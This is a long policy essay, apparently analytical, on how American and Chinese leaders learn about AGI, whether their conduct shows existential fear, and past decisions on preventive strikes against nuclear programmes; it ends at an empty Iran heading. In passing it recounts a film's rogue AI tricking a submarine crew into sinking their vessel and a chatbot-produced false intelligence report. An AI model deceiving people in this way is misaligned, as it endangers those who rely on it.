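The formal route to the president is the President's Daily Brief, a classified summary of what the intelligence agencies think he most needs to know. Presidents differ in how they use it. Politico reported that Trump had attended only 12 in-person briefings by early May 2025, though the White House replied that he received intelligence constantly.

The Director of National Intelligence oversees the brief. Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, took the job on 3 August 2026, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). Trump chose him in June, when Bill Pulte was about to become acting director and critics thought Pulte too inexperienced, according to Axios' *Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence* (2026). In October Trump also made Clayton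 the White House's AI czar, a job that DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, describes as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

Intelligence services usually try to keep assessment apart from policy, so that officials don't judge their own policies. Clayton now oversees the analysts who assess China's progress and also coordinates the effort to stay ahead of China. If the analysts conclude that China is about to overtake the United States, they are telling their boss that this effort is going badly. But a warning that convinces Clayton can reach the president quickly.

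The chief of staff largely controls who reaches the president. Susie Wiles had been the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, coordinating the departments and agencies that dealt with AI, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. Trump replaced her with Stephen Miller from 9 November, days after Republicans lost control of Congress (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). Miller favours a harder line on the Iran war (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026, *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller*). An adviser who favoured force against a nuclear power over AI might now find it easier to get a hearing, though Miller's position on Iran doesn't mean he would favour it himself.

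The table shows who held the main posts at the start of December 2026. Each office's likely emphasis is partly a guess based on its duties.

| Office | Holder | Likely emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence, and AI czar | Jay Clayton | Foreign threats and the American lead |
| Science office | Michael Kratsios | Research and faster American progress |
| Commerce Department's testing centre | No permanent director | What a model can do in tests |
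| Pentagon | Pete Hegseth, with Emil Michael in charge of technology | Military uses and the danger of slowing down |
| Treasury | Scott Bessent | Economic stability and avoiding accidents with China |
| National cyber director | Kirsten Davies (acting) | Attacks on networks |

The National Security Council staff is supposed to compare what these offices report and find out why they disagree. In May 2025, Marco Rubio became acting national security adviser while remaining secretary of state, and the administration cut dozens of the council's staff. A smaller staff is less likely to notice that two alarming reports rest on the same source.

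The testing centre, now called CAISSI, ought to be the best check on technical claims, since it has measured how far Chinese models trail American ones. But its director resigned in July after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

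Cairncross was gone within six weeks. Miller had reportedly argued that he lacked the credentials for the job (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) described the testing centre in November as having no head and issuing no reports. Moving its experts closer to the president could help them be heard, but it would also put them closer to people who want a particular answer. Even a fully staffed centre can test only the models it can obtain, which would probably not include a secret Chinese one.

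Bessent's role in the talks with China gives the Treasury an unusual part in this process. Before the September summit, he concentrated on creating a channel for the two governments to discuss serious AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). It wasn't clear which incidents would qualify. In November, Bessent said the new dialogue was meant to protect both countries and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). If the Pentagon reported something frightening at a Chinese laboratory, Bessent could at least ask Beijing about it. But his stake in the talks' success gives him a reason to believe a reassuring reply.

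The same officials disagree about regulation at home. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and Wiles encouraged some oversight of AI companies, while David Sacks and Michael were wary of anything that might slow the companies down. With Wiles gone, Bessent has lost an ally. But this division is a poor guide to who would support a strike on China, because someone who thinks AI is too dangerous to leave unregulated might be among the first to want either a strike or a treaty.

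All of them compete with everything else for the president's attention. Chorev and Predd observe in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) that national security leaders rarely choose what to care about. Their example is the September 11 attacks, which overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad. In late November 2026, an analyst with an ambiguous report about a Chinese data centre would have been competing with the Iran war and a run of technology outages, one of which had disrupted the National Security Agency's classified network.

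### The Chinese route

Xi's sources are harder to trace. The Ministry of State Security and military intelligence report on foreign threats. Xinhua also produces confidential reports for officials, known as internal references, and leaders write instructions on the ones that interest them. A scholar or ministry that gets a paper into this system may reach Xi without meeting him.

In 2023 the Chinese Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct national policy, and the science ministry does its daily work. State media have identified its head as Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who said of AI at Davos that a driver needs brakes. At least one person with regular access to Xi has therefore talked about AI's dangers in public. But the commission's main task is to make China self-sufficient in technology, so it would probably treat news of an American breakthrough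 as a reason to spend more on chips.

The lecturers at the Politburo's two study sessions on AI were both senior engineers. Gao Wen of Peking University, who lectured in 2018, is best known for work on video compression. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who lectured in 2025, works on computer vision. Neither is known for warning about superintelligence. Lecturers usually prepare for months and rehearse before officials, so Xi is unlikely to hear anything at a study session that his staff haven't already approved.

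Andrew Yao is a more plausible source of alarm. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, left Princeton for Tsinghua University in 2004, and has signed international statements warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. In June 2024 Xi publicly praised him in reply to a letter, which shows that Yao can get Xi's attention. But the published reply was mostly about training talented students and doing original research, and doesn't show whether Xi shares Yao's fears.

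What Xi fears about AGI may depend on who advises him first. Yao's warning applies to anyone's superintelligence, including China's, and supports limits on both countries. A security ministry would be more likely to warn about what Americans would do with a superintelligence that worked as they intended. Only the ministry's warning makes an American project look much more dangerous than a Chinese one.

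Chinese officials also have reason to be careful about what they tell Xi Jinping. The Communist Party expelled two former defence ministers in 2024 and a vice-chairman of its Central Military Commission in 2025. The official charges were corruption and breaches of discipline, not giving unwelcome advice, but the remaining officials know they could be removed too. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost argues that leaders miscalculate more often when their agencies can't share information or speak frankly to them. Several of his cases are from China.

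It isn't clear which way officials' fear of a leader would distort their reports about AGI. Xi has said that Western countries led by the United States are trying to contain and suppress China, so an official could please him by reporting that an American data centre has a hostile purpose. A report that China has nearly caught up could please him just as much, because he has also staked a great deal on self-reliance.

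### Films and scenarios

Leaders also learn about AI from films and from seeing what it can do. In 2023 Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, in which a rogue AI tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he saw "plenty more to worry about" in the film. Biden had also seen fake images of himself and his dog, and heard how well AI could clone a voice.

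That October he signed an order requiring the developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. His administration was already negotiating voluntary commitments with AI companies before the film came out, so the film can't have started this work, but it may have made an abstract worry vivid. Ronald Reagan had a similar experience in 1983, when he watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war by hacking a military computer. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan asked the country's top general whether this could really happen. The general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than that, and Reagan signed a directive on computer security the following year.

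In the interview where he raised the prospect of enslavement to Chinese AI, Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, China steals an American company's best model, AI takes over AI research, and American officials ask for plans to attack Chinese data centres. So Vance has encountered the idea of a strike in some detail, though he didn't endorse it, and reading a scenario is different from believing it.

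A leader's personal impressions of a rival can outweigh the analysis of intelligence agencies. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and intelligence agencies judged rivals' intentions before the Second World War and during the Cold War. Agencies tended to infer intentions from the number of weapons a rival had, while leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially from their own meetings with the other side. Trump's view of what Xi would do with AGI may therefore depend more on their meetings than on the President's Daily Brief.

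### How a warning changes on the way

Caveats often disappear because words are vaguer than the judgments behind them. In 1951 American intelligence reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, then deputy head of the office that wrote the estimate, meant odds of about 65%. A State Department official who had read the estimate had assumed the odds were much lower and was startled by Kent's figure. Kent then asked his colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed to the phrase, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

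Ten years later, the Joint Chiefs told John F. Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote that phrase later said he had meant about 30%. Kennedy approved the landing, which failed within three days.

Repeated reports can mislead a president as badly as vague ones. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that China is months from AGI. A defector then tells a story that is three times as likely to be told if it's true as if it's false. The president should now think the chance is 25%. But if three agencies each pass on the story without saying where it came from, and he treats their reports as independent, his estimate rises to 75%. If he also thinks there is a 60% chance that a Chinese AGI would lead to the loss he fears, *p* is 45% when it should be 15%. In the first table, an open attack needed 33% even with the loss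 at its maximum, so counting one defector three times can be enough to make a war seem justified.

Advisers also shape warnings to suit the leader. In the spring of 1941 Stalin was sure that Germany would not attack yet, and the head of Soviet military intelligence dismissed many reports of an invasion as British or German disinformation. Forty years later, Moscow ordered the KGB to look for signs of a Western nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that his colleagues reported signs they didn't believe in, because headquarters had asked for them. One sign was lighted windows in government buildings at night. A service ordered to watch for an American dash to superintelligence would also find plenty of weak evidence, such as lights on at night in San Francisco offices.

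Political scientist Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) finds that American leaders put the most pressure on intelligence analysts when they have publicly committed to a policy that important groups at home oppose. Trump has said publicly that America leads "by a lot" and that the danger of AI destroying humanity is a hoax, and he is fighting domestic critics over the second claim. An analyst would contradict the first claim by reporting that China has caught up, and the second by reporting that a Chinese laboratory is losing control of its AI. For now, this pressure probably makes an American strike less likely, because it discourages analysts from reporting frightening news. It would have the opposite effect under a president who had campaigned on the Chinese AI threat.

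Hendrycks and Khoja, writing in AI Frontiers, are confident that security agencies will understand the stakes of AGI. They may be right, but a leader may not believe what the agencies report. Stalin's spies warned him that Germany was planning to invade the Soviet Union in 1941, and he dismissed the warnings.

### Clark's dilemma

Leaders need better briefings on AGI, much of this suggests, but convincing them of its importance could make war more likely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised this objection in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2025), after reading a RAND paper on preventive attack. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* found the risk of attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. In Clark's summary, the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders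 are "AGI-pilled", or convinced of the technology's importance. He asked whether it is better to inform policymakers deeply about powerful AI, or mostly to avoid the subject and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive.

Clark didn't resolve the dilemma, but he relayed RAND's suggestion to spread out and harden data centres so that attacks would achieve less. This would help regardless of what leaders believed.

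Experts probably couldn't keep leaders from hearing about superintelligence by staying silent. Vance has read *AI 2027*, company leaders brief governments, and Trump has heard the case for slowing down and rejected it. If experts told a leader nothing, that leader might first take superintelligence seriously during a crisis, after hearing about it from an adviser who already wanted a strike. A leader who had thought about it for years would at least know which questions to ask the adviser.

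A briefing that covers only part of the subject can also make an attack look more worthwhile than either no briefing or a more complete one. Take a leader who puts *p* at 40% and thinks an open attack would work 60% of the time but would itself cause a loss of 20. If the leader thinks of AI as an ordinary industry and puts *L* at 30, the attack averts an expected loss of only 7. A briefing on decisive strategic advantage raises *L* to 100 and the averted loss to 24, so the attack now looks worthwhile. If the briefing also explains that the rival has hardened its data centres and kept copies of its models elsewhere, the leader's estimate of the chance of success might fall to 30%. The averted loss is then 12, which is less than the 20 the attack would cause, so the leader should hold back.

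That answer holds only if the facts weigh against an attack. If a rival's project were close to completion, decisive and easy to destroy, an honest and complete briefing would strengthen the case for attacking it. Deterrence through MAIM has the same problem, because a threat to sabotage a rival's project is credible only if the leader making it takes AGI seriously, and such a leader is also more likely to carry out the threat.

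## Do governments act as if the stakes were existential?

Leaders give up little by making speeches about AI, so actions that sacrifice money, trade or political support are better evidence of what they believe. A government that expects a rival's AGI to end its independence should be willing to make large sacrifices, which it would have little reason to make if it saw AI as one important industry among several.

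Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a government holds this fear. If 90% of fearful governments make alarming speeches and 80% of the others do too, hearing one should raise the analyst's estimate only to 22%. If 70% of fearful governments would cut the rival off from advanced chips completely, but only 10% of the others would, a complete cut-off should raise the estimate from 20% to 64%, and a refusal to impose one should lower it to 8%. These numbers are invented, and real governments also take drastic steps for other reasons, which weakens the evidence.

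| What a government convinced of existential stakes would probably do | What it costs | Other reasons to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the rival all advanced chips | Lost sales and trade retaliation | Ordinary military worries; protecting an industrial lead |
| Guard its laboratories like weapons sites | Slower research and fewer foreign staff | Protecting trade secrets |
| Take control of frontier AI projects | Money, and a fight with powerful companies | Safety at home; political control |
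| State red lines | Humiliation if the rival crosses one and nothing happens | Bargaining |
| Plan military options and hint at them | A higher risk of war | Armed forces plan for many wars they never expect to fight |

### American chip controls and chip sales

The chip controls are the most expensive step Washington has openly taken to slow Chinese AI. According to AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), the United States has imposed sweeping restrictions since 2022 on shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia has lost billions of dollars in sales. In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration tightened the controls, China banned exports of two chipmaking metals, gallium and germanium, to the United States.

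But late in 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200, which has more than six times the raw computing power of the chip he had cleared that July, and the government put a levy on the sales. The National Committee on US-China Relations, NCUSCR (2026), cites this "chip tax" and the government's stake in Intel as examples of a new industrial policy. Washington would probably not have allowed plutonium sales to the Soviet Union in return for a levy, which suggests that it does not consider these chips as dangerous.

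The controls also left a large loophole for four years, because Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips could rent them in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The timing put the meeting at some risk, so the rule is better evidence of concern than another speech would be.

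Even then, the H200 stayed on sale. After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed that it was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He called some Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers were using them in cyberattacks, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The sales and the new rule make sense together as an attempt to keep China a generation or two behind in chips. That policy is sensible for an important technology, but it would be odd for a government that saw AI as a mortal danger.

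### American control of the laboratories

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop the release of a frontier model. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two best models on 12 June, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

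Anthropic's models were available again on 1 July, 19 days later. The episode is good evidence that officials thought the models were dangerous, but they described a danger to infrastructure, and nothing they did suggested a contest for survival with China. They restricted who could use the models but let Anthropic keep them and train their successors. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the army ran the sites and read the scientists' mail.

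Washington has also responded mildly to the alleged copying of American models. On 8 September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying them through distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's embassy called the allegations baseless. The United States had made a similar accusation in April, and Trump flew to Beijing the next month. He received Xi for a state visit within about two weeks of the September accusation. Stopping distillation altogether would probably require closing the best models to the public, as a weapons laboratory would, and no American agency appears to have asked for that.

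No American official has publicly set a red line for a Chinese AI project or hinted at attacking one. The Pentagon may have secret plans for an attack, but secret plans can't serve as a warning.

### What China spends and what it gives away

China has put a lot of money into chips, but it has also subsidised solar panels, electric cars and high-speed rail on a huge scale, without thinking that falling behind in any of them would lead to its conquest. The third phase of its national chip fund, launched in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to invest over many years, which is about a fifth of China's official defence budget for 2025 alone. Provinces, state banks and tax breaks add much more, so nobody outside the government knows the total.

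China pursued the atom bomb with greater urgency than governments have shown over AGI. In 1961, during a famine that killed tens of millions of people, its leaders debated whether to suspend the bomb programme and decided to continue.

China's response to the H200 is better evidence of how its leaders see the stakes than its spending is. Bessent said that China had placed few orders while it tried to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. A leader who expected AGI to decide the country's fate within two or three years would want every H200 available. Ordering few makes more sense for a leader who expects a long contest and doesn't want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) also took a long view, predicting that further American curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. This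 evidence isn't conclusive, because price or fear of hidden tracking devices could also explain why China ordered so few.

Beijing guards some of its AI assets. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

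Chinese companies also keep publishing the weights of very capable models, which anyone, including the Pentagon, can download. A government that regarded these models as decisive weapons would stop the releases. But a country that is behind loses little by giving its models away, and it gains foreign users and takes business from American companies. The releases therefore show how Beijing sees today's models, but not necessarily how it would see a superintelligence.

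That could change if China took the lead. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said in August that he wouldn't be surprised if Chinese companies started dominating at the frontier by the end of 2027. If Beijing then ended the open releases and gave up the influence they bring, that would show how it saw the stakes much better than anything in Xi's speeches. The October draft would give Beijing some of the legal powers it would need to end them.

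### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

A government that feared a rival's AGI but wanted to avoid war would have strong reasons to negotiate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that American and Chinese officials first held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship, as it had climate talks, while the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, was more interested in managing the technology's risks.

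In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi revived the idea of government talks on AI, though only China said so at first. The fact sheet that the White House published on 17 May covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, Iran and North Korea, but not AI. Two days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold the talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump may have had political reasons for leaving AI out, but the omission would be strange if he thought the country's survival was at stake.

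US and Chinese trade negotiators took over much of the work. On 20 September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

After the Washington summit later that week, each government published its own version of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American version establishes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese version calls it an "AI Dialogue" and says "in November 2026". Both say it is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and both announce a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces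 the Chinese list of eight outcomes, in which AI comes seventh. The same text says that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Neither text defines an incident. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state media account, said the two sides needed to use the November talks to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen if one side failed to report. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was more worried about the talks going too far, and warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

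The channel between the two governments could matter even if neither side ever builds AGI, because it could help if an AI error led to a military confrontation. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays a CNN report that in spring 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.

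### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

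Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured at least minimal guardrails but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent described a firmer agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military rule and reports only that Xi wanted closer communication on AI safety risks and repeated his usual position on human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

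It isn't clear whether the dialogue itself met in November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session. The Chinese account of the summit doesn't mention one, and on 24 November Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next round as due that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

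The talks so far concern accidents and misunderstandings. A government afraid of domination would also want limits on training, a way to inspect data centres, or a promise that the leading country wouldn't use superintelligence against it. None of these appears in either government's published text. When Xi warned the United States in Shenzhen to "do the right thing" and avoid major disruption to relations, he was talking about Taiwan.

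### What the conduct suggests about belief

The simplest explanation is that neither leader believes a rival's AGI would threaten national survival. That would explain the chip sales, the open models, the brief American reaction to distillation and the slow progress of the dialogue. It also fits the tougher measures, since a government can restrict chips or withdraw a model because it worries about cyberattacks or losing industrial leadership.

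Leaders might instead believe in the danger but think it is years away. China's preference for its own chips fits this well, as does the run of new measures in the second half of 2026, if both governments were preparing for stronger systems. The H200 sales fit it badly, because a data centre can use a chip for five years or more. A president who feared Chinese AGI in 2030 would have to worry about chips sold in 2026, unless he was confident that America's lead would last anyway. Trump may be that confident, since he says the lead is large.

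A government that believed the stakes were existential could still prefer to negotiate, but it would probably have put security officials in charge and pressed for definitions before the second summit, let alone the third. Still, the arrangement the governments chose can be reasonably defended. Scholars at Fudan University note that the trade teams already had a fairly regular and stable channel, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Arms control has often started with modest steps too. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before the first treaty limiting their missiles.

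Secrecy is harder to rule out, especially in Beijing. Either government could be secretly sabotaging the other's projects or planning attacks. But if Washington secretly thought Chinese AGI was a mortal threat, selling China the chips to build it would be a very dangerous way to hide that belief. Beijing could hide a similar fear of American AGI more safely, because a country that is behind loses little by releasing open models and giving mild speeches. Its public conduct is therefore weaker evidence of what it believes.

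Each government's actions also affect how believable its threats are, because the other government can see them. An American threat to bomb a Chinese data centre would be hard to believe while Nvidia was still allowed to sell chips to the data centre's owner. Before risking a war, a frightened president could make the threat much more believable by ending those sales, putting the strongest American models under guard and telling Beijing privately what he would not accept.

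## What did leaders do when a rival was about to gain a dangerous weapon?

As far as the public knows, no leader has yet had to decide whether to bomb a rival's AGI project, but several have faced that decision about a rival's nuclear programme. They weighed a future loss they feared against the consequences of attacking now, and governments have since declassified much of what some of them said in private. Those records are better evidence of what leaders believed than speeches about AI are.

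The table summarises the main cases. The costs are the ones leaders expected, which in Iraq were far below the real ones.

| Case | Feared loss | How sure leaders were | Expected cost of attacking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and the Soviet bomb, 1945–54 | Nuclear attack on American cities | Certain of the bomb after 1949, unsure of its use | A third world war | No attack |
| US and the Chinese bomb, 1961–64 | America's position in Asia | Fairly sure of the bomb, divided over its effects | War with China | No attack |
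| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Destruction of Israel | Prime minister sure, advisers divided | Condemnation, limited retaliation | Air strike |
| US and Iraq, 2003 | Attack with weapons of mass destruction | Surer than the evidence allowed | A short war | Invasion |
| US and Syria, 2007 | Another hostile nuclear power | Sure of a reactor, not of a weapons programme | Political "blowback" | No attack |
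| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Destruction of Israel | Sure enough to act | Possible war with Syria | Air strike |
| US, Israel and Iran, 2025 | Destruction of Israel | Sure Iran was close, though it had probably not decided to build a bomb | Missile attacks on Israel and US bases | Air strikes |

### The United States and the Soviet bomb

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some American officers and politicians wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built its own. But the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. A 1949 military study found that the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities would not by itself make Moscow surrender, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime. The CIA also thought there was time, since it expected the first Soviet bomb in about mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

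NSC 68, a secret US policy paper from April 1950, predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to do serious damage in a surprise attack. It still rejected preventive war, arguing that an American attack probably wouldn't defeat the Soviet Union, that it would leave the Soviets able to dominate most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find it repugnant.

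President Dwight Eisenhower considered the case for preventive war. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state that if the arms race might never end, the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations was to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". He never acted on this. In 1954 he asked a group of officers what anyone would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, and by early 1955 official policy ruled out preventive war.

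By then Eisenhower was certain that the Soviet Union had the weapon, but he didn't know whether the Soviets would ever use it. He was also quite sure that a war would be terrible. A president could likewise be certain that China had AGI and still assign a low probability, *p*, to suffering the loss he feared from it.

### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

An adviser recalled that John F. Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified files to reconstruct what his administration considered doing about China's nuclear programme. Kennedy would wonder aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could take out the Chinese facilities. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought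 a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that it would be intolerable. Nobody in the government had yet analysed in depth what a Chinese bomb would change.

That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options from propaganda to blockade, sabotage, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. But in the covering note, the famously aggressive General Curtis LeMay called it "unrealistic" to use overt force, partly because China might retaliate and the conflict might grow. Soviet help would improve the odds, so in July Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask Nikita Khrushchev about joint action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said a bomb would make China more restrained. In September Taiwan offered commandos. Kennedy, who remembered the Bay of Pigs, asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly that far without China shooting them down.

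Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then supplied the missing analysis. His 1963 study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia. American forces could devastate China while China couldn't reach the United States, so Beijing would probably remain cautious and use its bomb to deter attack. In April 1964 he examined the case for striking and found that an attack might miss undiscovered sites, would delay the program by perhaps four or five years, and could provoke retaliation against Taiwan or American bases. In the break-even calculation, his findings implied a lower *L* (the feared loss), a lower *s* (the chance that an attack prevents it), and a higher *C* (the harm from attacking).

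Kennedy probably never saw the first study, and he died before the second was finished. President Lyndon Johnson received summaries of both. On 15 September 1964, his top advisers agreed that letting China test its bomb would be better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he approved. He was campaigning as the candidate of peace and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam, so the studies may not have been the reason for his decision. China tested the bomb on 16 October.

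American intelligence had badly misunderstood China's programme. Analysts expected a bomb made with plutonium from a plant at Baotou. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which they believed was unfinished. In August 1964 they still didn't expect a test that year. If commandos had destroyed Baotou that summer, Lanzhou would have kept running, and it had first produced uranium suitable for a bomb months earlier.

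China did not attack its neighbours in the way Kennedy had feared, and Burr and Richelson think an American strike would have done far more harm than good. Kennedy had greatly overestimated the stakes, even though everyone knew what an atom bomb could do. We can't tell whether he would have ordered a strike, since he had begun to ask hard questions about the plans.

### Israel's two air strikes

In June 1981, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, sent aircraft to destroy Iraq's Osirak reactor. He said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have built "three, four, five bombs" and that there would have been "another Holocaust" (quoted in Fuhrmann, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*). The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services had opposed the raid. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors were monitoring it.

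The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, but Israel faced little retaliation because Iraq was busy fighting Iran. Saddam then put far more people and money into a secret nuclear programme, so scholars still argue about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made one more likely.

In 2007 Israel found a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help, and its prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked George W. Bush to bomb it. In his memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush recalls that his intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. He told Olmert that he couldn't justify an attack unless the agencies said it was a weapons programme. He also expected "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning (quoted in Fuhrmann). Bush had already invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist.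 Israel bombed the reactor on its own that September and kept quiet about it, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

Israel and the United States had much the same evidence about the reactor but made opposite decisions. Suppose both saw a 30% chance that it would lead to the loss they feared, and a 90% chance that bombing would prevent that loss. If the loss (*L*) was 100 for Israel and 20 for the United States, an attack would avert an expected loss of 27 for Israel but only 5.4 for the United States. If attacking would itself cause a loss of 10, only Israel should attack. Beijing has more reason than Washington to fear for its survival, so it might likewise act on evidence that would not lead an American president to act.

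### Iraq in 2003

The invasion of Iraq is the clearest case of a leader going to war over an uncertain threat. According to a RAND study of preventive attack, American leaders focused more after the September 11 attacks on terrorists and the states that might supply them with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In October 2002 Bush warned that the country couldn't wait for final proof, because it might come as a mushroom cloud.

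In an estimate that month, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had no nuclear weapon but would probably have one within the decade. The State Department's analysts dissented, finding too little evidence that Iraq had restarted its programme. Inspectors later found that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. Officials expected the war to be short. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that it might last "six days, six weeks. I doubt six months." American troops stayed for more than eight years, and nearly 4,500 of them died, as did well over 100,000 Iraqis.

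Bush had other reasons for invading Iraq, including his wish to remove Saddam. But he didn't need to be certain about the weapons, because he thought the harm from them would be enormous and the harm from a war small. Four years later he was surer that Syria had a reactor than he could have been about any nuclear program in Iraq, but by then he knew how much harm a war could do, and he didn't attack.

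### Iran in 2025 and 2026

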